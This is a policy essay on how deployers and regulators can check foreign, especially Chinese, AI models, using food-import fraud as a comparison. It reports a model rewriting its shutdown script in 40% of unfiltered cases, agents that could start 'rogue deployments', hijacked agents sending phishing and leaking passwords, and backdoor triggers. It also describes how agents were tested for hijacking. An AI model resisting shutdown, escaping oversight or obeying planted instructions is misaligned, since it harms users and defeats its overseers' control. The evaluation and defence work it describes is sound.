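Current laws require deployers to know very little about how a foreign developer trained and tested its model. Requiring more makes sense only if deployers can find out more. A food importer can review its supplier's safety records, test the food, or pay for an audit of the factory. Similarly, an AI deployer can read what the developer publishes, test the model, or try to get an inspector into the developer's offices.

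### Where the danger arises

How much these checks reveal depends on where the danger arises. Some faults are visible in use. For example, if a model confuses two drugs with similar names, a deployer that tests enough suitable cases will see the mistake.

Other faults come from training and may appear only in conditions the deployer never tries. CAISI, the US testing centre, examined Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but with only 7% when questioned in English. An American firm that tested it only in English would have missed most of this, though customers who wrote in Chinese could have encountered it.

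Dangers can also arise at the developer before it releases a model or anyone imports one. Thieves might copy a powerful model from badly protected servers, or the developer's own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) might do damage. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. METR has also investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

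An import check can catch faults visible in use and some of the faults from training, but not dangers in the developer's own operations. Similarly, the verification rule for food imports covers whether Ecuadorian purée is safe to eat, not whether the factory might catch fire and kill its workers. An importer could still punish a careless developer by refusing to buy, if it learned of the carelessness and the developer needed the sale.

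### Reading the developer's documents

The quickest check is to read the model card, the page of information that accompanies a model. This takes an employee about an hour. The card for *GLM-5.3* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives its test settings in enough detail for a specialist to repeat the tests. On one test of hacking ability, for example, Z.ai gave the model 41 tasks and at most 300 rounds for each. A deployer can learn from the card how capable the model is, but the card is of little use for predicting whether the model will give patients bad advice.

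Developers often don't publish safety results. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the previous version of Z.ai's model, it looked for the developer's own figures on resisting attackers and refusing dangerous requests, but Z.ai had published none. NVIDIA's web page about Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking lists both the collection and the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

Chinese developers aren't unusually secretive. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* is part of the 2025 edition of an index that scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing, testing and users. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26, compared with 35 for OpenAI, 46 for Anthropic and 18 for the French developer Mistral. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more, but the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. The index covers much besides safety, so a high score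 doesn't mean that a model is safe.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to give technical information to companies that build products on their models, but it exempts free open-weight models without systemic risk from this requirement.

DeepSeek has begun to publish more. On 3 December 2026 it released a 12-page summary of how it manages the dangers of cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the company will test every model it plans to publish, and will run those tests without the filters it uses on its own servers. That is the right test for a deployer that downloads the model, because the download doesn't include the filters.

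Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that is weaker in a dangerous area than the strongest open-weight model available needs only the ordinary safety checks for that area. The threshold for stricter checks therefore rises whenever any company publishes a more dangerous open-weight model. An internal committee of at least seven people must approve the release of stronger models' weights. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

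DeepSeek also paid for an outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. The fee arrangement resembles the flat fee in the Gujarat trial, although DeepSeek still chose its evaluator. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. For a hospital that runs the downloaded model on its own computers, the relevant figure is 40% unless it adds its own filters.

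American developers publish longer documents, but readers can't check much of their contents. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section relies substantially on evidence that isn't public, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. METR's reviewers had seen some of the private evidence through other work with Anthropic. A deployer's compliance officer would have had only the report, and would probably have lacked the expertise to spot the weakness in the survey.

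Developers also choose which results to publish. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026, its own figures suggested the model matched American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results, included some that weren't public, and found that V4 Pro performed like a model about eight months old. Those tests measured ability, but a developer has the same reason to select flattering safety tests.

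### Testing the model

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and a customer can test a closed one through an ordinary account. A firm that downloads weights should first check the files. *Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), published by the security company F5 Labs, advises firms to confirm where the files came from, keep to one version, scan everything and try the model on an isolated system. It recommends Safetensors, a file format that holds only data, over Pickle, an older format that can run code when opened. A firm's ordinary IT staff could do this in a day or two. These checks protect the firm's computers, but a model in a clean file can still give dangerous advice.

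Testing how the model behaves takes more skill. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models show what a well-equipped tester can find:

| Model | Published | What the centre tested | Main safety findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, refusals, political bias | The most secure model was 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow an attacker's instructions |
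| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, censorship, adoption | Heavy censorship in Chinese; no tests of security or refusals |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability and cost | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, security, refusals | Resisted known attacks on agents; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking ability, with the UK's AI Security Institute | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |

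In the first of these evaluations, the centre compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST, which houses the centre, reports in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that attackers fed malicious instructions to agents built on the models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked users' passwords. This fault is visible in use and matters to any firm that lets a model read incoming email.

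CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much work a careful test involves. The centre downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and first reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its set-up. To test for hijacking, it built a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and planted instructions in them. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, picked the best one for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places, and then measured how often it worked on fresh cases. None worked on GLM-5.2. When the centre used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

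To test refusals, the centre sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. But when the centre asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused in ten tasks. Thirty requests is also a small sample, so even a model that refused all of them might comply with nearly 10% of such requests in the long run.

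*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, on a network with no defenders. The result is more useful to a government worried about criminals using the model than to a hospital deciding whether to use it, because the hospital's refusal would not stop criminals from downloading it.

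Behavioural tests can miss what a model hides or does differently when it detects a test. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect some of the differences in Chinese models.

### Objections to the American tests

The centre has a political assignment. Its tasks include assessing the AI of "adversaries", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. A deployer might reasonably suspect that it looks harder for faults in Chinese models, but its later findings don't all favour American companies. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. It also reported that GLM-5.2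 resisted hijacking well.

A stronger objection is that CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. In the GLM-5.2 tests of security and refusals, the American closed models ran as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on, while the Chinese models ran from downloaded weights on CAISI's own servers. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek tests also used downloaded weights. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the developers' own services might give different results. The comparison is therefore misleading for someone using DeepSeek's website, but about right for an American host that downloads the model and adds no filters. Even for that host, the results show only how easily a user can talk the model into misbehaving, whereas somebody with the weights can remove its refusals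 altogether.

Some of the tests are private, so outsiders can't repeat them and a deployer has to trust the centre's marking. But if the centre published every question, developers could train on them, and the next model's scores would be unreliable. Scores also depend on how the test is set up. The centre's two July reports give GLM-5.2 about 21% and 24% on the same hacking test, so a deployer shouldn't choose between models on a difference of a few points.

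For most deployers, the bigger problem is the gaps in the centre's testing. The centre concentrates on hacking, biology, political bias and general ability, and only two of its five evaluations tested refusals and resistance to hijacking. None tested whether a model recommends the right dose of warfarin, for example.

### Visiting the developer

A factory audit, the food rule's default for serious hazards, can reveal things that testing the product does not. The AI equivalent would be a team that examines the developer's internal test results, training records and security. If four specialists each charged $2,000 a day, three weeks of work would cost $120,000. The developer would also have to agree to give them access.

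Hardly any private buyer could get access to a developer's internal data, and the developers that have granted it are mostly American. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, is the best example of what outsiders can obtain. Anthropic gave METR internal data for it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

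A German company that buys Anthropic's models can therefore read METR's estimate but not most of the evidence behind it, so it has to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic's reason for the redactions would apply just as strongly to customers, since some of them compete with Anthropic and a single leak could expose the research. A food supplier can show its cleaning records in confidence to the handful of importers that buy from it, but a developer with many thousands of customers can't share its most sensitive research that way.

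The redacted evidence mostly concerned the danger that AI research at the developer might speed up faster than anyone can manage. It would not have told the German company whether the model gives its customers good answers. An audit could also uncover training faults, for example by showing which languages or illnesses the training data neglected. But a developer that gives its model away has little reason to open its files to hosts, and a willing one would probably choose its own auditors, as food suppliers do.

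### A hospital chooses a model

Suppose a hospital in Ohio wants a program that drafts discharge instructions. It plans to run an open-weight model, either GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. It has a small IT department and a pharmacy but no AI specialists.

The hospital's staff spend two days on the documents and find plenty about coding but nothing on discharge instructions. CAISI's results help a little. Kimi K3 is better at hacking tasks, which the hospital doesn't need, and the centre has published results on hijacking only for GLM-5.2. The staff also check outside rankings of medical knowledge. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* ranks that older model 29th of 95 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Passing exams is different from writing clear instructions for a frightened patient with six prescriptions, so the hospital has to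 run its own tests.

A hospital could remove the patients' names from 3,000 past discharges and have GLM-5.2 write instructions for each. At the $0.16 per test that Vals AI reports for Kimi K2 Thinking, the computing would cost about $480. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each answer, the checking would take 250 hours and cost $20,000 at $80 an hour.

If the pharmacists find no dangerous dose in the 3,000 drafts, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. If it discharges 15,000 patients a year, up to 15 of them could still get dangerous instructions. An automatic comparison of each draft with the prescription would be a sensible addition, because it costs little and works whatever the model's faults are.

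| Hazard | Where it arises | Possible check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in the instructions | Visible in use | 3,000 past cases, marked by pharmacists | Up to about 15 cases a year |
| Model obeys instructions planted in a referral letter | Visible in use | CAISI's results; the hospital's own planted letters | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
| Worse instructions in Spanish, or for children | Training | Separate results for each group | Small groups supply too few cases |
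| Wrong facts about a rarely used drug | Training | Extra cases for every high-risk drug the hospital stocks | Drugs and combinations not on the list |
| Model behaves differently after an update | Developer's later changes | Keep the tested version; repeat the tests before changing it | Little, if the hospital keeps to this |
| Theft of a more powerful model, or agents escaping control, at Z.ai | At the developer before release | None | All of it |

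The rows on training show why an import check can catch only some faults of that kind. If 150 of the 3,000 patients were children and the pharmacists found no dangerous dose among them, the true rate of dangerous doses for children could still be as high as 2%. The hospital can fix this by adding cases, but only for groups it thinks of, and it could overlook one, as WanaBana overlooked lead.

The checks cost roughly $25,000 including staff time, well below the $200,000 in the earlier illustration. They are affordable because the hospital uses the model for one narrow job and employs people who can recognize a right answer. A cloud company offering the same model to anyone for any purpose can't test every use, but it is better placed to test for hijacking and harmful requests, which vary little between customers.

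### Could one evaluation serve many deployers?

If 500 hospitals choose GLM-5.2 for the same job, one set of hijacking tests could serve them all. Some shared evaluations already exist. CAISI's reports are free to use, and the centre has agreed to support testing for the General Services Administration when the federal government buys AI. In China, the state research institute CAICT has run a safety benchmark with industry since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes it as the best of three Chinese evaluations for regular updates.

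Sharing test results works well for faults that don't depend on the user, but a hospital's copy of the model may differ from the one the evaluator tested. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that uses less memory, because Z.ai seems to serve that version itself. A hospital with cheaper machines might compress the model further and get worse answers. The hospital's instructions to the model, its records and any further training would also change the results. The hospital would still have to test its own program, but it could skip the general security tests if its copy matched the evaluator's.

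An evaluation also has to be available before deployers choose a model. According to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the think tank CNAS has proposed that the US Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared a week after the model's release and before the planned publication of its weights, but it covered only hacking. The broader report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after release. Three days would probably be enough for a warning about an obvious weakness, but not for the testing the hospital needs.

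The evaluator may not last. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, reports that the centre had lost two directors since April, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials now report informally to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported plans to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politics or the AI industry could influence the findings, while others think the move could bring the centre more money and attention. By early December, though, the centre's website listed an item on GLM-5.3 and a draft guide to evaluation.

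A mistake in a shared evaluation would also affect everyone who relied on it. If 500 hospitals each ran their own hijacking tests, some would do them badly, but one might find a weakness the others had missed and warn them. With a single evaluation, a weakness the evaluator missed would be present at all 500. Having a second body repeat a sample of the tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, would reduce this risk and cost much less than 500 separate evaluations.

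Suppose the centre discovered a serious weakness in GLM-5.2 a year after the hospitals had installed it. It could publish a warning, but it would have no list of the hospitals using the model. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track. By contrast, when the FDA learns of a contaminated food, it can look up who imported it.

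## How do sellers get round import rules, and would the same methods work for AI?

A customs entry identifies the importer of a contaminated food only if the entry is truthful. Some sellers lie on it or name a shell company as the importer. The best-documented fraud of this kind involved Chinese honey.

### Honey under a false origin

In December 2001 the US Commerce Department decided that Chinese honey was selling below its fair value and imposed duties of up to 221%, which later became a flat $2.63 per kilogram. In October 2002 the FDA issued an import alert for honey containing chloramphenicol, an antibiotic it does not allow in honey. Chinese exporters began sending honey to middlemen in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam, who relabelled it as local and shipped it on (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). Other exporters labelled the containers as rice syrup.

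Import fraud can involve elaborate false paperwork. Jun Yang, a broker in Houston, arranged 158 entries of supposedly Malaysian honey worth about $22 million. The Southern Shrimp Alliance, an American industry group that campaigns against import fraud, reports that his plea agreement lists false certificates of origin, invoices, packing lists and bills of lading. He also kept a presentation on how much honey Malaysia produces.

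Customs officers had little chance of spotting the illegal honey imports from the documents. Federal investigators, who began the case in 2008, made more progress by working inside the trade. Honey Holding, a large Texan supplier, agreed to cooperate and in June 2011 let an undercover agent pose as its director of procurement. In 2013 prosecutors charged two companies and five people, who had allegedly avoided more than $180 million in duties, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, in *Two Companies And Five Individuals Charged With Roles In Illegal Honey Imports*.

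Groeb Farms of Michigan admitted that two former executives had knowingly bought smuggled Chinese honey. The company's audits and inspections had raised substantial concerns, but the executives carried on and gave the board false information. The checks had worked, but the people running the fraud could ignore the results. A verification duty for AI would have the same weakness if bad findings went only to the manager who chose the model.

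Groeb avoided $78.8 million in duties and paid a $2 million fine, which prosecutors based on what the company could afford. Honey Holding avoided $33.4 million and paid $1 million. Both companies had to set up compliance programmes, and honey companies created True Source Honey, their own system of audits and origin tests.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement later counted nine convictions from the honey investigations and ten foreign defendants who were still fugitives. American law had reached brokers and buyers based in the United States much more easily than the exporters, which is the basic argument for putting legal duties on importers.

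### Products built on an undisclosed model

The closest AI counterpart is a product whose maker does not disclose that it is built on a foreign model. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched Composer 2 and presented it as evidence of its own research strength. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours of the launch a developer called Fynn intercepted Cursor's traffic and found "kimi-k2p5" in the model's name. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder said the company should have disclosed this.

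Fynn was partly lucky, because Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly did so again for Composer 2. No authority took part in the discovery, and Cursor had not smuggled anything. Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, but VentureBeat questions whether Cursor had met the licence's requirement to credit Kimi.

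Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much computing as the base model, or about nine times the threshold above which the European Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model. Cursor would then have to document its changes, which it could hardly do without naming the base model. It has since become more open. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a newsletter article, says that Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi's weights and followed a training recipe that Cursor had published.

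### Resale through third countries

There is no recorded case of a developer sending a model through a third country to escape an import rule, probably because few such rules are in force. In the closest documented cases, Chinese customers have gotten around American developers' refusal to serve them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are registered, because some Chinese firms had been buying access through subsidiaries in other countries.

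Banned customers can also buy from a reseller. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, some of them through services that resell access to its models. It said one network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and had replaced banned accounts with new ones. Importers of foreign models could use similar networks, with the reseller in a country that has no import rules for AI.

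A reseller can also supply a different model from the one it advertises. *KBF* (2026) tests for this by asking the reseller's service factual questions and comparing its behaviour with the genuine service's. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because it shows only that the two services differed under the test's conditions.

### Importers that exist only on paper

Honey Holding bought from at least seven shell companies that Chinese producers controlled. Hung Yi Lin, a Californian, was the American agent for at least 12 such importers, which declared hundreds of containers of honey as sugars and syrups. The honey had a declared value of nearly $11.5 million, and the scheme avoided $39.2 million in duties. Lin received a three-year prison sentence, according to ICE.

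A new company also benefits from a clean record. Prosecutors alleged that one Chinese honey producer set up a front company in 2006 to apply for the special duty rate available to new shippers. The Commerce Department gave the front company a preliminary rate of zero.

American customs law makes this easier than the food rule does. The importer of record, the party responsible to customs for a shipment, can be a foreign company with no presence in the United States. International Trade Insights (2026) explains that such a company needs only an importer number, a bond and an American agent to receive legal papers. The food rule requires a separate importer in the United States, though that can be an agent who signed a form.

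In March 2026 Representative Jodey Arrington introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress to tighten the rules for importers, the *Securing Accountability in Foreign Entries Act* (H.R. 7812, 2026). Most importers would need a real place of business in the United States, not just a mailbox or an agent's office. They would also need at least one owner or full-time employee who is a citizen or permanent resident, and an employee who also works for another importer would not count. Importers would have to pay duties from a bank account in their own name or that of an American company they own, and any continuous bond would have to be at least $100,000. Companies from Canada, Australia and countries with equivalent rules would be exempt from the residence requirement.

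Senator Bill Cassidy's office (2026), announcing the Senate version, quotes Arrington as saying that foreign companies, often backed by adversaries like China, use loopholes to avoid trade enforcement. PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 7812 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still shows the House bill in committee. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

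The bill would have made Lin's scheme more awkward, since each of her 12 importers would have needed its own premises and employee. But each importer avoided about $3.3 million on average, so a $100,000 bond would have covered only 3% of the loss. The bill would mainly help by giving investigators a person to question and a bank account to follow.

An AI developer can change its legal home instead of setting up a shell. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. The company was under pressure from American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, so safety rules don't seem to have been the reason. A move like this could defeat a rule that applies only to Chinese developers, unless the rule also depends on who owns or controls the company, as the American connected-vehicle rule does. A duty to check every foreign developer would still apply if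 the developer moved to another foreign country, and if it moved to the importing country, the regulator could deal with it directly.

There is no recorded case of an AI host closing and reopening under a new name to avoid a safety duty. The replacement accounts that Anthropic described suggest that a small reseller could do so easily.

### Trying another port

When the FDA refuses a shipment, the importer may be able to remove the goods and try another port, a practice called port shopping. Southern Shrimp Alliance's *House Health Subcommittee Advances Destruction of Hazardous Imports Act* gives two examples. In May 2023 a large importer pleaded guilty to trying to bring back 2,100 cartons of frozen Chinese eels that the FDA had refused because they contained a carcinogenic drug. In 2026 a scientist told a House hearing that muffins containing plastic had been refused at one port, entered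 through another, and ended up on sale at a national coffee chain.

The Alliance represents American shrimpers who compete with imports, but the FDA itself has also repeatedly asked, since its 2023 budget year, for the power to destroy refused goods that pose a serious health risk. In 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill, H.R. 2715, that would grant that power and let importers appeal.

The FDA has also made the trick harder without a new law. In August 2025 it replaced its five regional import review teams with one national team, which warns every port when it finds a dangerous product. Four months later the FDA reported that reviews were 66% faster, but it did not say how many refused goods the team had caught on a second attempt.

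When one buyer rejected a shipment of honey, sellers sometimes offered it to another. Prosecutors charged Donald Couture, a Canadian distributor, with sending a second buyer four container loads without disclosing that an American buyer had rejected them for containing a banned antibiotic. A company that tests and rejects a foreign AI model could prevent a similar resale by telling the regulator. The EU's AI Act will require importers to do this when they find that a high-risk system is dangerous.

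When a regulator blocks one route for an AI system, others may stay open, so the seller doesn't need to try again. No regulator can destroy every copy of a model the way the FDA could burn a container of eels. Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. The weights of DeepSeek's models stayed on Hugging Face, where Italian companies could still download them without DeepSeek having to do anything.

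### False test results

A supplier may also forge safety test results, as the Chinese maker of soy protein did with its bacteria tests. There is no recorded case of an AI developer forging a safety certificate, but one has supplied a different model for testing from the one it released.

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation. Its announcement called that version experimental, but many readers assumed it was the model they could download. The published model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, and LMArena changed its rules to make this harder to repeat. Testers can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by downloading the published file instead of accepting a version from the developer.

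### Small parcels and direct downloads

Until 2025, shipments worth up to $800 could enter the United States free of duty with little paperwork, so a seller could mail goods directly to thousands of customers without a commercial importer. The government ended the duty exemption for Chinese parcels in May 2025 and for the rest of the world in August. The FDA also let many low-value shipments through without review until July 2025.

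Downloading a model is the AI equivalent of importing a small parcel under the US customs exemption, and it is legal. Someone who runs a Chinese model at home hasn't evaded anything, but a company that downloads the same model for thousands of employees can leave an identical download record. The United States could end its parcel exemption by requiring a proper customs entry for every box. To do the same for AI, it would have to make repositories such as Hugging Face record who downloads which models, and people could still copy the files from one another.

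### Tampering further up the chain

Food can also become dangerous before it reaches the supplier the importer checks. This happened to the cinnamon in WanaBana's pouches, probably at a spice mill outside the FDA's authority.

AI developers sometimes train a model on the answers of another company's model, a method called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. It warned that models made this way could have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. An importer that checked only Moonshot's training methods might never learn what another company's model had contributed. Anthropic could do little more than close the accounts, much as the FDA could do little about the spice mill.

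### Testing where a model came from

Laboratories can often trace honey by its pollen. But Mother Earth News' *Honey Laundering* describes a Food Safety News investigation in which tests could not identify the origin of more than three quarters of the honey bought in shops, because processors had filtered the pollen out. By contrast, further training usually doesn't hide an AI model's origin, at least when the tester has the weights.

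Training begins from random numbers, and the finished model keeps traces of them. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that these traces survived further training on varied data. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, look for these traces in the table where a model stores each word or word fragment as a list of numbers. They calculate the rotation that best lines up one model's table with another's. Almost no rotation is needed if the models share an ancestor, while the rotation is random if they don't.

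The test's score, c, is about zero for unrelated models and n for identical ones. A cheat could shuffle the columns of the table, so the test looks for the reordering that gives the highest score and corrects for the n! reorderings it could have chosen. The probability that two unrelated models would score at least c is then roughly

p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

For a small version of Alibaba's Qwen with n = 896, c is significant only above about 102. Zhang and Goldstein discarded this model's word table and trained the model with a new vocabulary and an empty table. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, c was 94.5, too low for the test to detect anything. After 3.3 billion it was 179.6, which is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, and it continued to rise. Adding noise did not hide the model's origin either. Noise as large as the numbers in the table left the score at 99.8% of its maximum, but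 cut the model's mark on a multiple-choice exam from 50% to 27%, little better than guessing.

A regulator often won't have the weights, because companies such as Cursor run their models on their own servers. Other tests use only the model's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, asked pairs of models to continue 3,000 random scraps of text and counted how often they chose the same next token. A suspected parent has to match the tested model significantly more often than every unrelated model in a comparison group does. The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of this group. With only four randomly chosen comparison models, more than 90% of the parents the test named in one varied collection of models were wrong.

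In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the suspect model's answers to the suspected parent and measure how likely the parent would have been to choose each word, then do the same with unrelated models for comparison. The method needs the parent's weights but not the suspect's, so it suits a domestic product suspected of using a Chinese open-weight model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested several answer-only methods on the same models Zhang and Goldstein used, so the results can be compared directly.

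| Test | What the tester needs | Derivatives found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Goldstein | Both models' weights | 100% | None on the benchmark |
| Four earlier methods on the same benchmark | Both models' weights | 37% to 99% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Best answer-only method in *Reading Between the Lines*, same benchmark | Answers from both | 37% | 1% of unrelated pairs |
| Yang and colleagues | The parent's weights and the suspect's answers | 54% to 100%, depending on the parent | 3% of unrelated pairs |
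| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both | 80% to 90% | 5% to 10% of the matches reported |

Most of the derivatives in these tests had fairly light changes, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression. Nikolić and colleagues say that heavy further training can cause a derivative to be missed, and they did not test against people trying to hide one. Cursor's training was heavy, so an answer-only test might well have missed Kimi in Composer 2. Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches even for models trained on trillions of additional tokens.

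Even a 3% false alarm rate causes problems when a regulator screens many products. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI products use an undeclared foreign model, and an answer-only test detects 90% of them. It correctly flags 18 products and wrongly flags about 29, so most of the flagged companies are innocent. The regulator would then need to test the weights of all 47. A foreign developer could refuse to hand over its weights, which is a good reason to put the duty on the domestic company, since the law could require that company to give inspectors access to the weights.

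### What a match proves

Even tests of weights have led to disputed accusations. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared how much the weights vary from layer to layer in different models. It found a correlation of 0.927 between the patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, and alleged that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied it.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tried that method on pairs of models from a collection of more than 110. They found that scores for independent models overlapped substantially with scores for different-sized models from the same series, including around 0.92. They had rescaled the scores, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The method also found 99% of derivatives on the benchmark in the table. I would therefore treat the Huawei result as a good reason to investigate, but not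 as proof. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models of unclear origin.

A South Korean dispute shows how to settle whether a company trained its own model or copied one. In January 2026 the head of one AI company accused another, Upstage, of copying a Chinese model because some of the two models' weights were almost identical, but weights of that type look alike in many unrelated models. Upstage opened its training records to outsiders, and the accuser apologised. An importer rule could require companies that claim to have trained their own model to keep such records.

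*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes two further limits of its test. The test can show that two models share an ancestor but not which company copied the other, so a regulator would also need release dates or records. It also can't detect distillation, because it classes a model trained from scratch on another model's answers as unrelated. Otherwise, the test is hard to fool. It separated related from unrelated models perfectly in experiments, and reshuffling the weights without changing how the model behaves did not affect its score. But the main language-model experiment included only 24 unrelated pairs, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 12%.

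### Which methods are easier with AI?

Some of the food sellers' methods become easier with AI, while others become more difficult to hide:

| Method | Compared with food | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the origin | Easier to do, but easier to prove | Renaming a model costs nothing, but its weights keep traces of its ancestry |
| Paper importers | Easier for small resellers, harder for big hosts | New accounts are cheap, but data centres and business customers are not |
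| Trying another route after a refusal | Much easier | The model may already be in the country, and nobody can recall every copy |
| False test results | Harder for open weights | Anyone can repeat the test on the published file |
| Avoiding the importer altogether | Much easier | A download creates no customs entry |
| Tampering further up the chain | Easier | Ancestry tests do not detect distillation |

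A regulator would therefore have the best chance of enforcing the rules against large commercial deployers. A company that serves a foreign model to thousands of businesses has contracts, staff who know which model it runs, and money to lose. VentureBeat put Cursor's value at $29.3 billion, whereas Groeb could afford a fine of only $2 million. Individuals and small firms that download models would mostly go unnoticed.

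How many large companies would cheat depends on how much the rule costs them. Lin's importers would have paid $39.2 million in duties on honey worth $11.5 million, so obeying the law would have more than quadrupled their costs. The $200,000 check in the earlier example would take 0.2% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue, but 40% for one with $500,000.

If the foreign model fails the check and the company has to replace it, switching from an open model to a closed one would multiply its bill by more than five at the average prices quoted earlier. The company would then have a stronger incentive to evade the rule than the honey importers had, unless a cheap model that has passed the check is available.

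## Would bans, government testing or direct regulation work better?

Importer liability burdens small firms most, and they are also the hardest to catch. A government might therefore prefer to ban certain foreign models, test models itself, or rely on foreign governments to police their own developers. It could also regulate foreign developers directly or reward those that obtain a private certificate.

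### Banning models by company or country

A ban needs little evidence, because officials only have to establish who made a model. Its supporters add that some dangers don't show up in tests. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase, and even a careful importer might miss this. The Chinese authorities could also demand a company's user data, and the importer could do nothing about it.

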